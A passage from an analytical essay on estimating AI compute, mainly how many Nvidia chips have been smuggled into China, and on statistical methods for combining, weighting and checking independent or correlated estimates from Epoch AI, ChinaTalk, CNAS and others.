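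The two chip counts are compatible because one describes a training run and the other a stock. DeepSeek states in its report that its costs exclude earlier research and experiments. The larger count also includes chips that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, which used them for trading.

Patel and colleagues also reject a claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. They believe that it had about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, and had ordered many of the weaker H20s. If the other 30,000 were all H20s, the total would be

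10,000 + 10,000 + 30,000 × 0.15 = 24,500 H100e

This is about half the capacity of 50,000 H100s.

The evidence for a large stock is suggestive. High-Flyer bought 10,000 of the older A100s in 2021, before the export controls, and DeepSeek advertised access to tens of thousands of chips in its job postings. Beyond this, Patel and colleagues mostly state what they believe and refer readers to SemiAnalysis's own model of the chip market. The evidence for a small stock is weaker still, because the 2,048 chips in DeepSeek's report are only a lower bound on what it could use.

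Spending at other companies gives a rough idea of how many chips DeepSeek needed for the research behind V3. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development. From stock-market filings, they estimate 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. If V3's final training run made up a share in this range of DeepSeek's research computing for a year, the total was 12 to 29 million chip-hours, or 1,400 to 3,300 H800s running all year. The real stock was presumably larger, because research chips are often idle and DeepSeek also trained other models and served users. But V3 alone does not show that DeepSeek had tens of thousands of chips.

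No public evidence has settled the figure of 50,000, and the debate now concerns newer chips. Unemployment Labs found Blackwell patterns in six models that four Chinese companies had released since April 2026, including two versions of DeepSeek V4. The group estimated, from the size of V4-Pro and the data it would need, that training took thousands of Blackwells two to three months. It also estimated that some of the clusters behind these models cost $200 million to $300 million, at about $70,000 per chip, which implies roughly 2,900 to 4,300 chips.

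These chips may not be part of the smuggled stock. Mahadik, in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*, notes that Chinese companies use data centres in countries such as Malaysia, where Nvidia is allowed to sell Blackwells. However, a US official told Reuters before V4's release that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia. The official did not say how DeepSeek had got the chips or how Washington knew, according to The Insider's *Китайский стартап DeepSeek обучил новую ИИ-модель*. If the official is right about the location, the chips are in China illegally, but the model's weights cannot show where it was trained.

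### Closed models

When a developer keeps the weights private, outsiders cannot even count the parameters. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of such models from whatever evidence is available:

| Model | Epoch AI's estimate, operations | Epoch AI's label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision |
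| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High-precision |

The GPT-4 figure comes from second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the training run. Epoch AI used benchmarks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. For Grok-3, it had statements about the hardware and training time from the developer, xAI, and its owner, Elon Musk.

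Epoch AI grades its estimates by whether the 90% interval extends by a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. If these grades correspond to the three labels, as seems likely, GPT-4.5 has an interval of 6.4 × 10²⁴ to 6.4 × 10²⁶ operations and could have used more than Grok-3. Epoch AI grades GPT-4 inconsistently, giving it the widest interval in the explanation of its methods and the middle one in its table.

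Epoch AI gives narrower ranges for some models. Its estimate of OpenAI's spending gives GPT-4o an 80% interval of 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI thinks training Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶. For o1 and o3, it says only that training probably exceeded 10²⁵. These reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and the extra computing raises their benchmark scores, which makes those scores an unreliable guide to training compute.

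Test scores can be a misleading guide to training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it performed better on many tasks, so an analyst ranking the two by test scores would probably have put them in the wrong order.

Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI concentrated on post-training. New techniques could achieve the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. Applying them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time, data and experiments than OpenAI could manage while competitors were catching up. Epoch AI had no exact figure for either model, so its conclusion depends partly on this account of OpenAI's choices. The conclusion also applies only to the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research computing was on course to rise from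 about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### Reinforcement learning and experiments

Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training, so an analyst could safely ignore post-training. Developers have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, although Epoch AI did not expect that pace to last much more than a year.

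This weakens the parameters-and-data route, because the model itself writes most of the text that it learns from in reinforcement learning. The size of the original data set gives no clue to how much it writes. For R1-Zero, the first stage of the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, Epoch AI estimated

8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 answers × 4,000 tokens ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens

2.1 trillion × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6.2 × 10²³ operations

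The multiplier is 8 instead of 6 because generating long answers with this design takes extra arithmetic. The result is about a fifth of V3's pre-training compute. Epoch AI took the number of steps and the answer length from DeepSeek's paper on R1, but had to take the numbers of questions and answers from DeepSeek's earlier work. With 512 questions per step, the estimate would be half as large.

Converting these operations into chip-hours is also harder, because chips usually run further below their peak when they generate text. Epoch AI argued in early 2025 that R1's reinforcement learning could have taken as many chip-hours as pre-training only if utilisation had fallen to about 5%, which it considered unrealistic. A year later, Denain and Wu assumed 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in the main text of their Epoch AI article and 1% to 10% in its appendix. By those figures, 5% is quite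 possible, and R1 may have cost several times the $1 million that Epoch AI estimated. However, DeepSeek would have charged a customer only about $2.2 million to generate that many tokens, which is evidence against a very high cost.

Reinforcement learning also makes it less clear which operations to count toward a model's training compute. DeepSeek used one of its R1-series models to help teach V3 to reason, but the 5,000 hours it lists for V3's post-training do not seem to include training the R1-series model. The same question applies to experiments on a larger scale. By Denain and Wu's figures, the three companies spent 4 to 10 times as much on research computing as on their final training runs.

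### Models of 2026

In late November 2026, Epoch AI's table of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations contained no closed model released that year. In July, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It had predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but nobody can check the prediction without an estimate of their training compute.

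Epoch AI has instead begun to estimate the computing that whole companies use. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five leading developers, and its *Publications* includes an estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Spent entirely on H100s at $2 an hour and 30% utilisation, that sum would have bought about 5 × 10²⁷ 16-bit operations, ten times Grok 4's total. Much of the money must have gone on serving customers and on experiments, but newer chips perform more operations per dollar, so this figure is not a strict upper bound on a single training run.

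## Combining several estimates into one

An analyst may have one estimate from revenue, another from court cases and a third from the models a company has trained. Before combining them, the analyst has to know whether each covers a different part of the stock or they all cover the whole stock. The analyst should add estimates of different parts but merge estimates of the whole into a single figure.

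Confusing the two tasks leads to large errors. Epoch AI's smuggling model gives a median of 530,000 H100e from evidence of diversion and 700,000 from evidence of resale. Both figures are meant to cover all the chips smuggled into China through 2025, so adding them would count most chips twice and give 1.23 million. The model's medians for 2024 and 2025 cover different parts of the stock, so averaging them would give about 320,000, or half the total.

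Two estimates may overlap by an unknown amount. The Supermicro case involves about 80,000 chips and the Financial Times's report on the black market about 24,000, but nobody knows how many chips are in both. If both counts are right, the total is between 80,000 (if the Supermicro case includes every chip in the report) and 104,000 (if they don't overlap).

### Adding parts

Epoch AI's median estimates of smuggling are 159,000 H100e for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025. These add up to 639,000, but its published median for the two years combined is 663,000.

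The median of the total should be higher than the sum of the yearly medians, because the estimates extend further above their medians than below them. The estimate for 2025, for example, has a median of 480,000 and a 90% interval of 189,000 to 1,289,000, so the top of the interval is 809,000 above the median and the bottom only 291,000 below. When the simulation adds a high draw for one year to a low draw for another, the high draw raises the total by more than the low draw reduces it.

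Means do add. If both years are lognormal, their means are about 187,000 and 569,000, so the mean of the total is about 756,000. The spread depends on the correlation r between the two years:

variance of total = s₁² + s₂² + 2r × s₁ × s₂

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, about 116,000 and 363,000. Approximating the total as lognormal gives these results:

| Correlation between years | Median, H100e | 90% interval |
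|---|---|---|
| 0 | 675,000 | 310,000 to 1.5 million |
| 0.33 | 663,000 | 285,000 to 1.5 million |
| 1 | 639,000 | 253,000 to 1.7 million |
| Published total | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The medians and the ends of the intervals add up exactly only in the third row. The published total is close to the second row. Some correlation is likely, since an error in the assumed detection rate would probably affect both years in the same direction.

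An expected total is the sum of the means of its parts. For example, Chinese companies have about 1.11 million H100e of legally bought Nvidia chips and Huawei chips. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips gives 1.77 million, but adding the mean gives almost 1.87 million.

### Merging two estimates of the same whole

The diversion estimate has a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million H100e, and the resale estimate has one of 230,000 to 2.3 million. If both are treated as lognormal, their standard deviations on the log scale are σ₁ = 0.66 and σ₂ = 0.70. There are several ways to merge them, each based on a different assumption about how the two estimates could be wrong.

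The simplest is a mixture, which statisticians also call a linear pool. It averages the probabilities that the two estimates give to each possible value x:

f(x) = w × f₁(x) + (1 − w) × f₂(x)

In a simulation, the computer picks one of the two models at random for each draw, choosing the first with probability w. This suits an analyst who thinks one of the models is right but doesn't know which. With equal weights, the median is about 610,000 and the 90% interval is 195,000 to 1.9 million.

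A mixture's interval does not narrow to reflect agreement between the estimates. Its low end always lies between the low ends of the two inputs, and its high end between their high ends, so ten identical estimates would give the same interval as one. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) proves that if each input is well calibrated, meaning roughly that its 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time, the mixture is generally too wide.

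One alternative is to average the quantiles, taking the mean of the two low ends, the mean of the two medians and so on. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, this gives the same mean as a mixture but tends to give a narrower distribution. The choice between the two methods makes almost no difference for Epoch AI's two sides, because they overlap so much. A mixture's extra width is useful when the individual forecasts are too narrow. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) points out that this sometimes happens, and that averaging their quantiles can then produce a result that is too narrow as well.

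### What Epoch AI did

Epoch AI describes its combined estimate as a "weighted blend" with more weight on diversion, because that side relies on indictments with specific quantities. A note explains that, for each run of the simulation, Epoch AI took one value from each side and recorded the average of the two. "Weighted blend" could also describe a mixture, but the published interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million rules that out because its low end is higher than the low end of either input.

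Averaging draws narrows the interval because both draws are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction. It also raises the median. Suppose the diversion draw is half its median, or 265,000, and the resale draw is double its median, or 1.4 million. The average is then about 830,000. If the diversion draw is instead doubled and the resale draw halved, the average is about 705,000. In both cases the errors cancel in ratio terms, but the average is well above 609,000, the midpoint of the two medians on a logarithmic scale.

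Averaging independent draws from the two lognormals with equal weights gives a median of about 680,000 and an interval of roughly 300,000 to 1.6 million. Putting about 60% of the weight on the diversion estimate lowers the median to around 660,000, which matches the published figure.

The upward shift is hard to justify when the two sides estimate the same number. If both had a median of 600,000 and a spread of 0.68, averaging their draws would give a median of about 665,000. Averaging more such estimates would bring the median closer to their mean, about 756,000. Averaging the logarithms of the draws would avoid the shift. In Epoch AI's case the shift is small compared with the uncertainty, but an analyst who averaged five or six skewed estimates this way should expect a noticeable bias.

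### Precision weighting

Another method treats each estimate as a measurement of the true value with a random error. The analyst works out how likely each measurement would be for every possible true value and multiplies the likelihoods together. With lognormal estimates, this amounts to a weighted average of the logarithms, in which each estimate has a weight of 1/σ²:

combined log estimate = (y₁/σ₁² + y₂/σ₂²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

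combined σ = 1 ÷ √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the logarithms of the two medians. The weights are 2.27 for diversion and 2.04 for resale, or 53% and 47%. The combined estimate has a σ of 0.48, a median of about 605,000, and a 90% interval of 270,000 to 1.3 million.

This is the narrowest result so far, and it requires the strongest assumptions. The errors must be independent, neither method can be biased, and the stated intervals must be accurate. The two estimates also shouldn't rely on the same prior opinion. If Epoch AI chose wide or narrow ranges for both estimates partly because of a general sense of how much smuggling was plausible, multiplying the likelihoods counts that opinion twice.

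The method also accounts for judgements about the quality of evidence through the width of each interval. An analyst who trusts the indictments more should give the diversion side a narrower interval. Widening the interval for weak evidence and then also reducing the evidence's weight would penalise the same weakness twice.

Precision weighting is closely related to the logarithmic pool, which multiplies the probabilities after raising each to a power. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example with three possible outcomes. One expert gives them probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives 75%, 5% and 20%. Taking the geometric mean for each outcome and rescaling to a total of 100% gives 75%, 15% and 10%. A mixture would give 67.5%, 20.5% and 12%. The second outcome gets a lower probability in the logarithmic pool because one expert thought it very unlikely.

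With powers of one half, as in that example, the logarithmic pool of Epoch AI's two sides has an interval of about 197,000 to 1.9 million, almost the same as the mixture's. With powers of one, the pool becomes precision weighting. Choosing the powers therefore means judging how much separate information the two estimates contain, from one estimate's worth to two.

### What correlation costs

Suppose that n estimates each have a variance of σ² and that the correlation between the errors of any two is r. The variance of their average is 1/n² times the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ²:

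variance = (nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²) ÷ n² = σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

The same expression can be written as

variance = rσ² + (1 − r)σ² ÷ n

Adding estimates reduces only the second term. The variance never falls below rσ², because averaging can't remove an error that all the estimates share.

With independent estimates, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal shows how many independent estimates the correlated ones are worth:

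effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation | 2 estimates | 5 estimates | 20 estimates | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Five estimates correlated at 0.5 provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and adding more can never provide more than two independent ones would. The formula goes back to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which calls the upper bounds on precision "remarkably low". *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) concludes that another correlated expert usually adds very little.

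Economists can measure the correlation between forecasters' errors because they eventually learn the true values. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) studied American professional forecasters from 1968 to 2023 and found a correlation of about 0.8 for economic growth and 0.6 for inflation. For forecasts one quarter ahead, averaging five forecasters reduced the mean squared error by 16% for growth and 34% for inflation. Averaging fifteen reduced it by only another 3 and 6 percentage points.

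Experts' judgements are also highly correlated in other fields. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These figures tend to exaggerate how much the experts' errors have in common, because two excellent forecasters would agree almost perfectly just by usually being right.

Nobody can measure r for Epoch AI's two estimates, because there is only one smuggled stock and its true size is unknown. The analyst has to assume a value and check how much the result depends on it. With r = 0.5, the two estimates carry as much information as 1.33 independent ones, and an equally weighted average of their logarithms gives about 610,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 1.6 million. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, which developed a model for such cases, also found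 the combined distribution quite sensitive to dependence between sources.

The weights that minimise the variance also depend on the correlation. At r = 0.5, the best weight on diversion is 55%, which moves the median only to about 600,000. Above r = 0.95, the formula would give the resale side a negative weight. Acting on that would be absurd here, because the analyst doesn't know the correlation or the two spreads accurately enough. Diebold and colleagues note that simple averages do surprisingly well in practice, and that equal weights are optimal when all the estimates have the same variance and the same correlation with each other. Equal weights are a sensible default for two estimates as similar as these.

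Here are the results side by side, with the chance that the smuggled stock is below 300,000 H100e:

| Method | Median, H100e | 90% interval | Below 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion alone | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million | 20% |
| Resale alone | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million | 11% |
| Equal mixture | 610,000 | 195,000 to 1.9 million | 15% |
| Average of draws, equal weights | 680,000 | 300,000 to 1.6 million | 5% |
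| Precision weighting, independent | 605,000 | 270,000 to 1.3 million | 7% |
| Average of logarithms, r = 0.5 | 610,000 | 230,000 to 1.6 million | 12% |
| Epoch AI's published estimate | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | just over 5% |

The choice of method barely changes the median relative to the width of the intervals, but it matters more for the low end. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that more than 300,000 H100e reached China. That fits its combined estimate reasonably well, but the diversion side alone leaves a 20% chance that fewer did. Most of the added confidence comes from treating the two sides as independent. Unless there is a good argument for independence, 230,000 is easier to defend as the low end than 290,000.

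### When estimates conflict

Epoch AI's resale and diversion estimates don't differ significantly. Their medians differ by 0.28 on the logarithmic scale, and the standard error of that difference is √(0.66² + 0.70²), or 0.96, if the errors are independent. But this test is very weak, because the difference would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the resale estimate were at least about 3.5 million, or 6.6 times the diversion estimate. Either method could be wrong by a factor of three and the two estimates would still appear to agree.

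*Titanic overconfidence* (Dixson, Pintar and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in measurements of the tiny lines on computer chips. Large stated uncertainties can hide errors that nobody has accounted for, which the paper calls "dark uncertainty". As the methods improve and the stated uncertainties shrink, disagreements between measurements become apparent.

To see what the different rules do with a real conflict, suppose that one source estimates a stock at 100,000 and another at 1 million, each with a 90% interval extending by a factor of 1.5 in either direction:

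| Method | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Precision weighting, independent | 316,000 | 237,000 to 421,000 |
| Average of quantiles | 550,000 | 367,000 to 825,000 |
| Equal mixture | anywhere between the two estimates | 73,000 to 1.4 million |

Precision weighting gives the narrowest interval, but in a range that is almost impossible according to both sources. The formula for the combined σ doesn't include the distance between the estimates, so the interval would be just as narrow in ratio terms if they had been identical. The mixture at least keeps both possibilities. Its two humps have almost no probability between them, so a single best guess would be misleading.

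An analyst should look for ordinary mistakes before trying more elaborate methods. For conflicting medical trials, training slides from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, list four steps: checking for data-entry errors, exploring the differences between groups of studies, reconsidering the measure, and not combining the results. Estimates of AI chips have needed the same checks. Counting Oracle's chips twice caused a data error of about 1 million H100e, and the gap between SemiAnalysis's figure and Epoch AI's may come largely from what SemiAnalysis meant by 1.5 gigawatts.

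**Widening the interval.** If the conflict survives these checks and the analyst has no idea which source is wrong, the honest response is a wider interval. Medical researchers usually do this with a random-effects model, which assumes that each study has an additional error of unknown size. They estimate the spread of these errors, τ, from how much the studies disagree. Cochrane (2022) gives the resulting weight:

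weight = 1 ÷ (σ² + τ²)

In the example, τ is about 1.6, far larger than the stated σ of 0.25. The combined estimate is still 316,000, but the interval becomes 48,000 to 2.1 million.

Dixson and colleagues applied this model to three methods of measuring lines about 13 nanometres wide and got a total uncertainty of ±0.8 nanometres at 95% coverage. A model that assumed no hidden errors gave an uncertainty as small as a fifth of that. The industry's target is ±0.17 nanometres, so an engineer using the simpler model could have wrongly concluded that combining methods had met it.

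Physicists have often used an older correction, the Birge ratio. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (2019) explains that this method multiplies all the stated errors by the same factor, large enough to make the results consistent. In the example, the Birge ratio gives the same interval as random effects because the two stated errors are equal. When the errors differ, the Birge ratio keeps the original weights, so a source with a very small stated error still dominates, whereas a random-effects model makes the weights more equal. In simulations reported in *Bayesian model selection* (2021), random effects also performed better when the analyst had chosen the wrong model.

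Neither correction works well with only two estimates, because two numbers give very little information about τ. *Random effects meta‐analysis* cites evidence that the conventional calculation can give falsely high precision. The standard small-sample adjustment would widen the interval in the example so that it runs from about 200 chips to 450 million.

A drug may really work better in one trial than in another, so the mean effect across medical trials is meaningful. But a hidden stock of chips has one true size, and the mean of several estimates is close to it only if the methods' hidden errors cancel out. If every method misses the same chips, a random-effects average will be too low, and the result won't show the error.

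When there is good reason to trust one estimate over another, averaging them can make the result worse. For August 1942, an estimate based on serial numbers put German tank production at 327 a month, while the conventional estimate was 1,550. The simple average of the two is about 940 and the geometric mean about 710. Either might have looked like a cautious compromise, but both are more than double the true figure of 342.

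The reason for doubting a source has to be how it produced its number. In the German case, the contradictory reports behind the conventional estimate were reason enough. Being far from the other estimates is a weaker reason. Dixson and colleagues criticise comparisons between national measurement laboratories that exclude inconsistent results to reduce the uncertainty of the average. The remaining results then look more consistent than the methods are. With concealed stocks, the outlier may also be the only source with information about the hidden part.

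**Treating the gap as evidence.** Two sources may disagree because somebody has falsified one of them. Averaging what China and Malaysia recorded for the same server trade gives $2.2 billion, which matches neither country's records and hides the $3.2 billion difference that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Similarly, averaging Megaspeed's 136,000 imported chips with the 86,000 that Nvidia found would give 111,000 and hide the more important fact that 50,000 were missing.

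Weighting estimates by their stated precision can give a false declaration too much weight. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips, with a stated error of 2%, and an outside analyst estimates 400,000, give or take a factor of two. The formula gives almost all the weight to the declaration and puts the total at about 100,100. A company can state a false figure as precisely as a true one, so the stated error should not determine the declaration's weight.

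A gap between two sources is good evidence of concealment if both should record the same thing, somebody has a motive to falsify one of them, and the gap is in the direction that such falsification would produce. The trade gap meets the last two conditions, since smugglers would want to hide exports from Malaysian officials. The first is less certain, because part of the gap may come from differences in bookkeeping. A comparison with the gap for ordinary electronics, which nobody needs to smuggle, would help show how large that part is.

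If the gap does reflect smuggling, it implies a separate partial estimate of roughly 90,000 to 180,000 H100e. This covers only the route through Malaysia, while Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 covers all routes. The analyst should therefore add estimates for the other routes to the Malaysia figure before combining the total with Epoch AI's.

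## When two estimates are really independent

Treating Epoch AI's two estimates of smuggled chips as independent gave the narrowest combined interval. Estimates are independent if their errors are unrelated, so learning that one is too high would give an analyst no reason to think the other is too. Independent estimates can still be close together, since two accurate ones will both be near the true number.

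Estimates made separately are not always independent. Two analysts who have never met may use the same wrong price for a chip, two methods that look very different may depend on the same court case, and several agencies may publish the same count. But one analyst working alone can produce independent estimates. For example, Epoch AI checked its count of CoreWeave's chips against CoreWeave's revenue, which it hadn't used to make the count.

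### Two counts of China's computing power

In April 2026 ChinaTalk published two estimates of how much AI computing power China has. Aqib Zakaria added up the supply of chips, while Nick Corvino worked backwards from the demand for them. They did not share their numbers until both had finished, and both arrived at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. Zakaria thought this suggested they were on the right track.

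ChinaTalk's supply count has four parts:

| Source of chips | Median, H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese chipmakers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk added up the low ends and the high ends separately, as it did for its smuggling total. If the errors in the four estimates were unrelated, the interval would be roughly 2.2 to 3.9 million.

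Rented chips are the largest part, and Zakaria calls them "the mother of all uncertainties". He gave a range for each foreign cluster he knew Chinese companies were using, such as one that ByteDance uses in Johor, Malaysia, and added an allowance for undiscovered clusters. A month later, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) put the rented total between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The top of that range is all the capacity cloud companies had left to rent out after American AI developers had taken their share. King thinks the true figure is probably near the bottom and describes ChinaTalk's estimate as similar. But both estimates rely on press reports about Chinese companies' foreign data centres, probably including some of the same reports.

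The demand count starts from the work the chips do. Corvino estimates that running AI models for users takes 237,000 H100e working continuously. The largest category is business customers, at about 50,000. He puts surveillance, military and industrial uses at 45,000, the number he trusts least. Chips that serve users are not always busy, so he assumes they work 55% of the time.

For training, he estimates that Chinese developers use 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training cluster that runs for four months a year at 80% utilisation supplies 2,336 hours per chip. So, in ChinaTalk's figures,

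chips for running models = 237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000

chips for training = 298 million ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000

installed base ≈ 558,000

total stock = 558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The last step is meant to allow for chips that are in transit, in reserve or not yet running. Corvino thinks utilisation could be anywhere from 10% to 30%. At 10% the stock would be 5.6 million H100e, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. The same workloads would imply 28% utilisation if China had 2 million H100e and 14% if it had 4 million. Both are within his range, so he could have found agreement with almost any supply count between 1.9 and 5.6 million.

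He also uses the 20% inconsistently. He defines it as the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are in use at a given moment, but he divides 558,000 by it, and that figure already includes idle chips. On average, only 237,000 H100e would be busy serving users and about 34,000 busy training. Dividing their sum by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half the published 2.8 million. Getting 2.8 million requires reading the 20% as the share of chips installed in working clusters, which would mean that four out of five chips were in boxes, in reserve or still being set up.

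Corvino based the range on conversations and commonly used figures. But nobody can know what share of a country's chips is in use without knowing how many chips there are, so the 20% may depend on an earlier guess about the stock he was trying to estimate.

### Whether the counts cover the same chips

Zakaria's total includes about 1 million H100e in other countries. It is less clear whether Corvino's includes chips abroad. He starts from the work that Chinese companies need done, wherever they do it, but his last step scales this up to all the chips China has bought, which don't include rented ones.

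If his result covers only chips that Chinese companies own, the comparable supply figure is 1.8 million, and the two counts differ by a factor of about 1.5. His result would match that figure only if fleet utilisation were 31%, just outside his range. If his result also covers rented chips, 20% utilisation is probably too low for those chips, because a company that pays by the hour is unlikely to leave most of them idle.

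Differences in coverage can also make estimates seem to conflict when they don't. Epoch AI says that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, while ChinaTalk's estimate is about 14% of the same world total. Epoch AI excludes smuggled chips, rented chips, and chips from smaller Chinese chipmakers. Without these, ChinaTalk's figure falls to just under 6%.

### What agreement is worth

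An analyst can express the value of agreement between two estimates as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of agreement if the methods work divided by its probability if they don't.

Suppose that, when the two counts work, each has a 90% interval extending by a factor of 2 on either side of the truth, and that their errors are independent. The chance that they land within 10% of each other is then about 13%. Now suppose that the demand count contains no information about the stock, and that Corvino could have arrived at any number between 1 million and 10 million, with equal chances on a logarithmic scale. He would still have landed within 10% of the supply count about 8% of the time. So

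likelihood ratio = 13% ÷ 8% ≈ 1.5

Someone who had thought there was a 50% chance that the demand count worked should raise that only to 60%, even though the match is striking.

The real medians differ by only about 2%, but a gap that small is no stronger evidence that the demand count works. Its probability is 2.7% if the count works and 1.7% if it doesn't, which gives the same ratio. Agreement would be much better evidence if the methods were more precise. With a 90% interval of only 10% either way on each count, the two would have about a 75% chance of landing within 10% of each other if the demand count works, and the ratio would be about 9.

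Very close agreement between two rough methods can be a reason for suspicion. Suppose there was a 5% chance that some hidden influence affected both counts, and that such an influence would make a match within 10% about 80% likely. Seeing the match should then raise the chance of such an influence to about 25%. Zakaria and Corvino kept their numbers from each other, which is a good reason to start with a low figure.

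Corvino himself warns that it is "entirely possible we're both wrong in ways that happen to equalize". Official figures on tokens show how this could happen within his own calculation. Chinese officials put daily use at 100 trillion tokens at the end of 2025 and 140 trillion by March 2026, according to the Fujian provincial government (2026). Corvino assumes that an H100e processes 0.8 million tokens an hour, or 19.2 million a day. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article pointed out what this implies:

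140 trillion ÷ 19.2 million ≈ 7.3 million H100e

That is about 30 times Corvino's 237,000 and more than a third of all the AI computing power in the world at the end of 2025. China almost certainly doesn't have that many chips serving users, so the assumed speed is probably far too low for most of these tokens. If Corvino underestimated both the number of tokens and the speed of the chips by a factor of about 30, the two errors would cancel and his 237,000 could be about right, so correcting only one of them would make the estimate worse.

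### Shared ancestry

The published estimates of smuggling are not independent, because the two later estimates both draw on the one Grunewald and Fist made for CNAS. ChinaTalk also relies on Epoch AI's data for other parts of its supply count.

| Estimate | What it takes from earlier work |
|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, smuggling in 2024 | CNAS's median of 140,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk, smuggling in 2025 | CNAS's 2024 estimate as a starting point |
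| Epoch AI, resale side | CNAS's number of dealers for 2024 and its range of sales per dealer |
| ChinaTalk, legal imports and Huawei chips | Epoch AI's sales data |

ChinaTalk reused CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips, treating it as 140,000 H100e. But CNAS had assumed that about a third of the chips were older A100s, and Epoch AI converts CNAS's estimate to 103,000 H100e.

About 1.3 million of the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counts inside China come from Epoch AI's data or from CNAS. Epoch AI's own figures for legally bought, Huawei and smuggled chips add up to 1.77 million. The close match is weak confirmation, because the two totals mostly use the same numbers. The differences between them happen to cancel almost exactly. ChinaTalk counts about 208,000 fewer smuggled H100e than Epoch AI, but it includes about 203,000 from Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei, which Epoch AI leaves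 out.

The estimates also depend on some of the same news. When prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges, ChinaTalk raised the lower bound in its simulation, and its median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. The same case makes up half of the allegations on Epoch AI's list. In the hand calculation for the diversion side, it accounted for about 340,000 of the 610,000 H100e. If the charges turned out to be false, both estimates would have been too high for the same reason, and comparing them would not have revealed the error.

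How much a shared input matters depends on how much of the uncertainty it causes. For two estimates with the same spread,

correlation of errors = variance from shared inputs ÷ total variance

If two estimates each have a σ of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale and their shared inputs contribute a σ of 0.3, their correlation is 0.09 ÷ 0.25, or 0.36. By the formula for correlated estimates, the two together carry as much information as about 1.5 independent ones. If the shared inputs contribute 0.45, the correlation rises to 0.81 and the equivalent number falls to 1.1.

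Some shared data is harmless. Five smuggling cases appear in both of Epoch AI's tables, one for diversion and one for resale, but they make up only about 3% of the computing capacity on the diversion side. Sales per dealer matter much more, because they cause most of the uncertainty in the CNAS estimate for small dealers. Epoch AI took its range for sales per dealer from CNAS, so if that range is too high, both estimates are too high.

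The CNAS estimate itself draws on earlier reports. Grunewald and Fist say that six news outlets independently reported large-scale smuggling. Six outlets are unlikely to have invented the same trade, so their reports are good evidence that it exists. They are weaker evidence of its size, because reporters may have interviewed the same dealers or heard the same rumours. For example, a Chinese start-up founder told the Financial Times in 2024 that there were more than 100,000 H100s in China. The founder may have had good information, or may have been repeating a number heard from others in the trade.

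### Circular reporting

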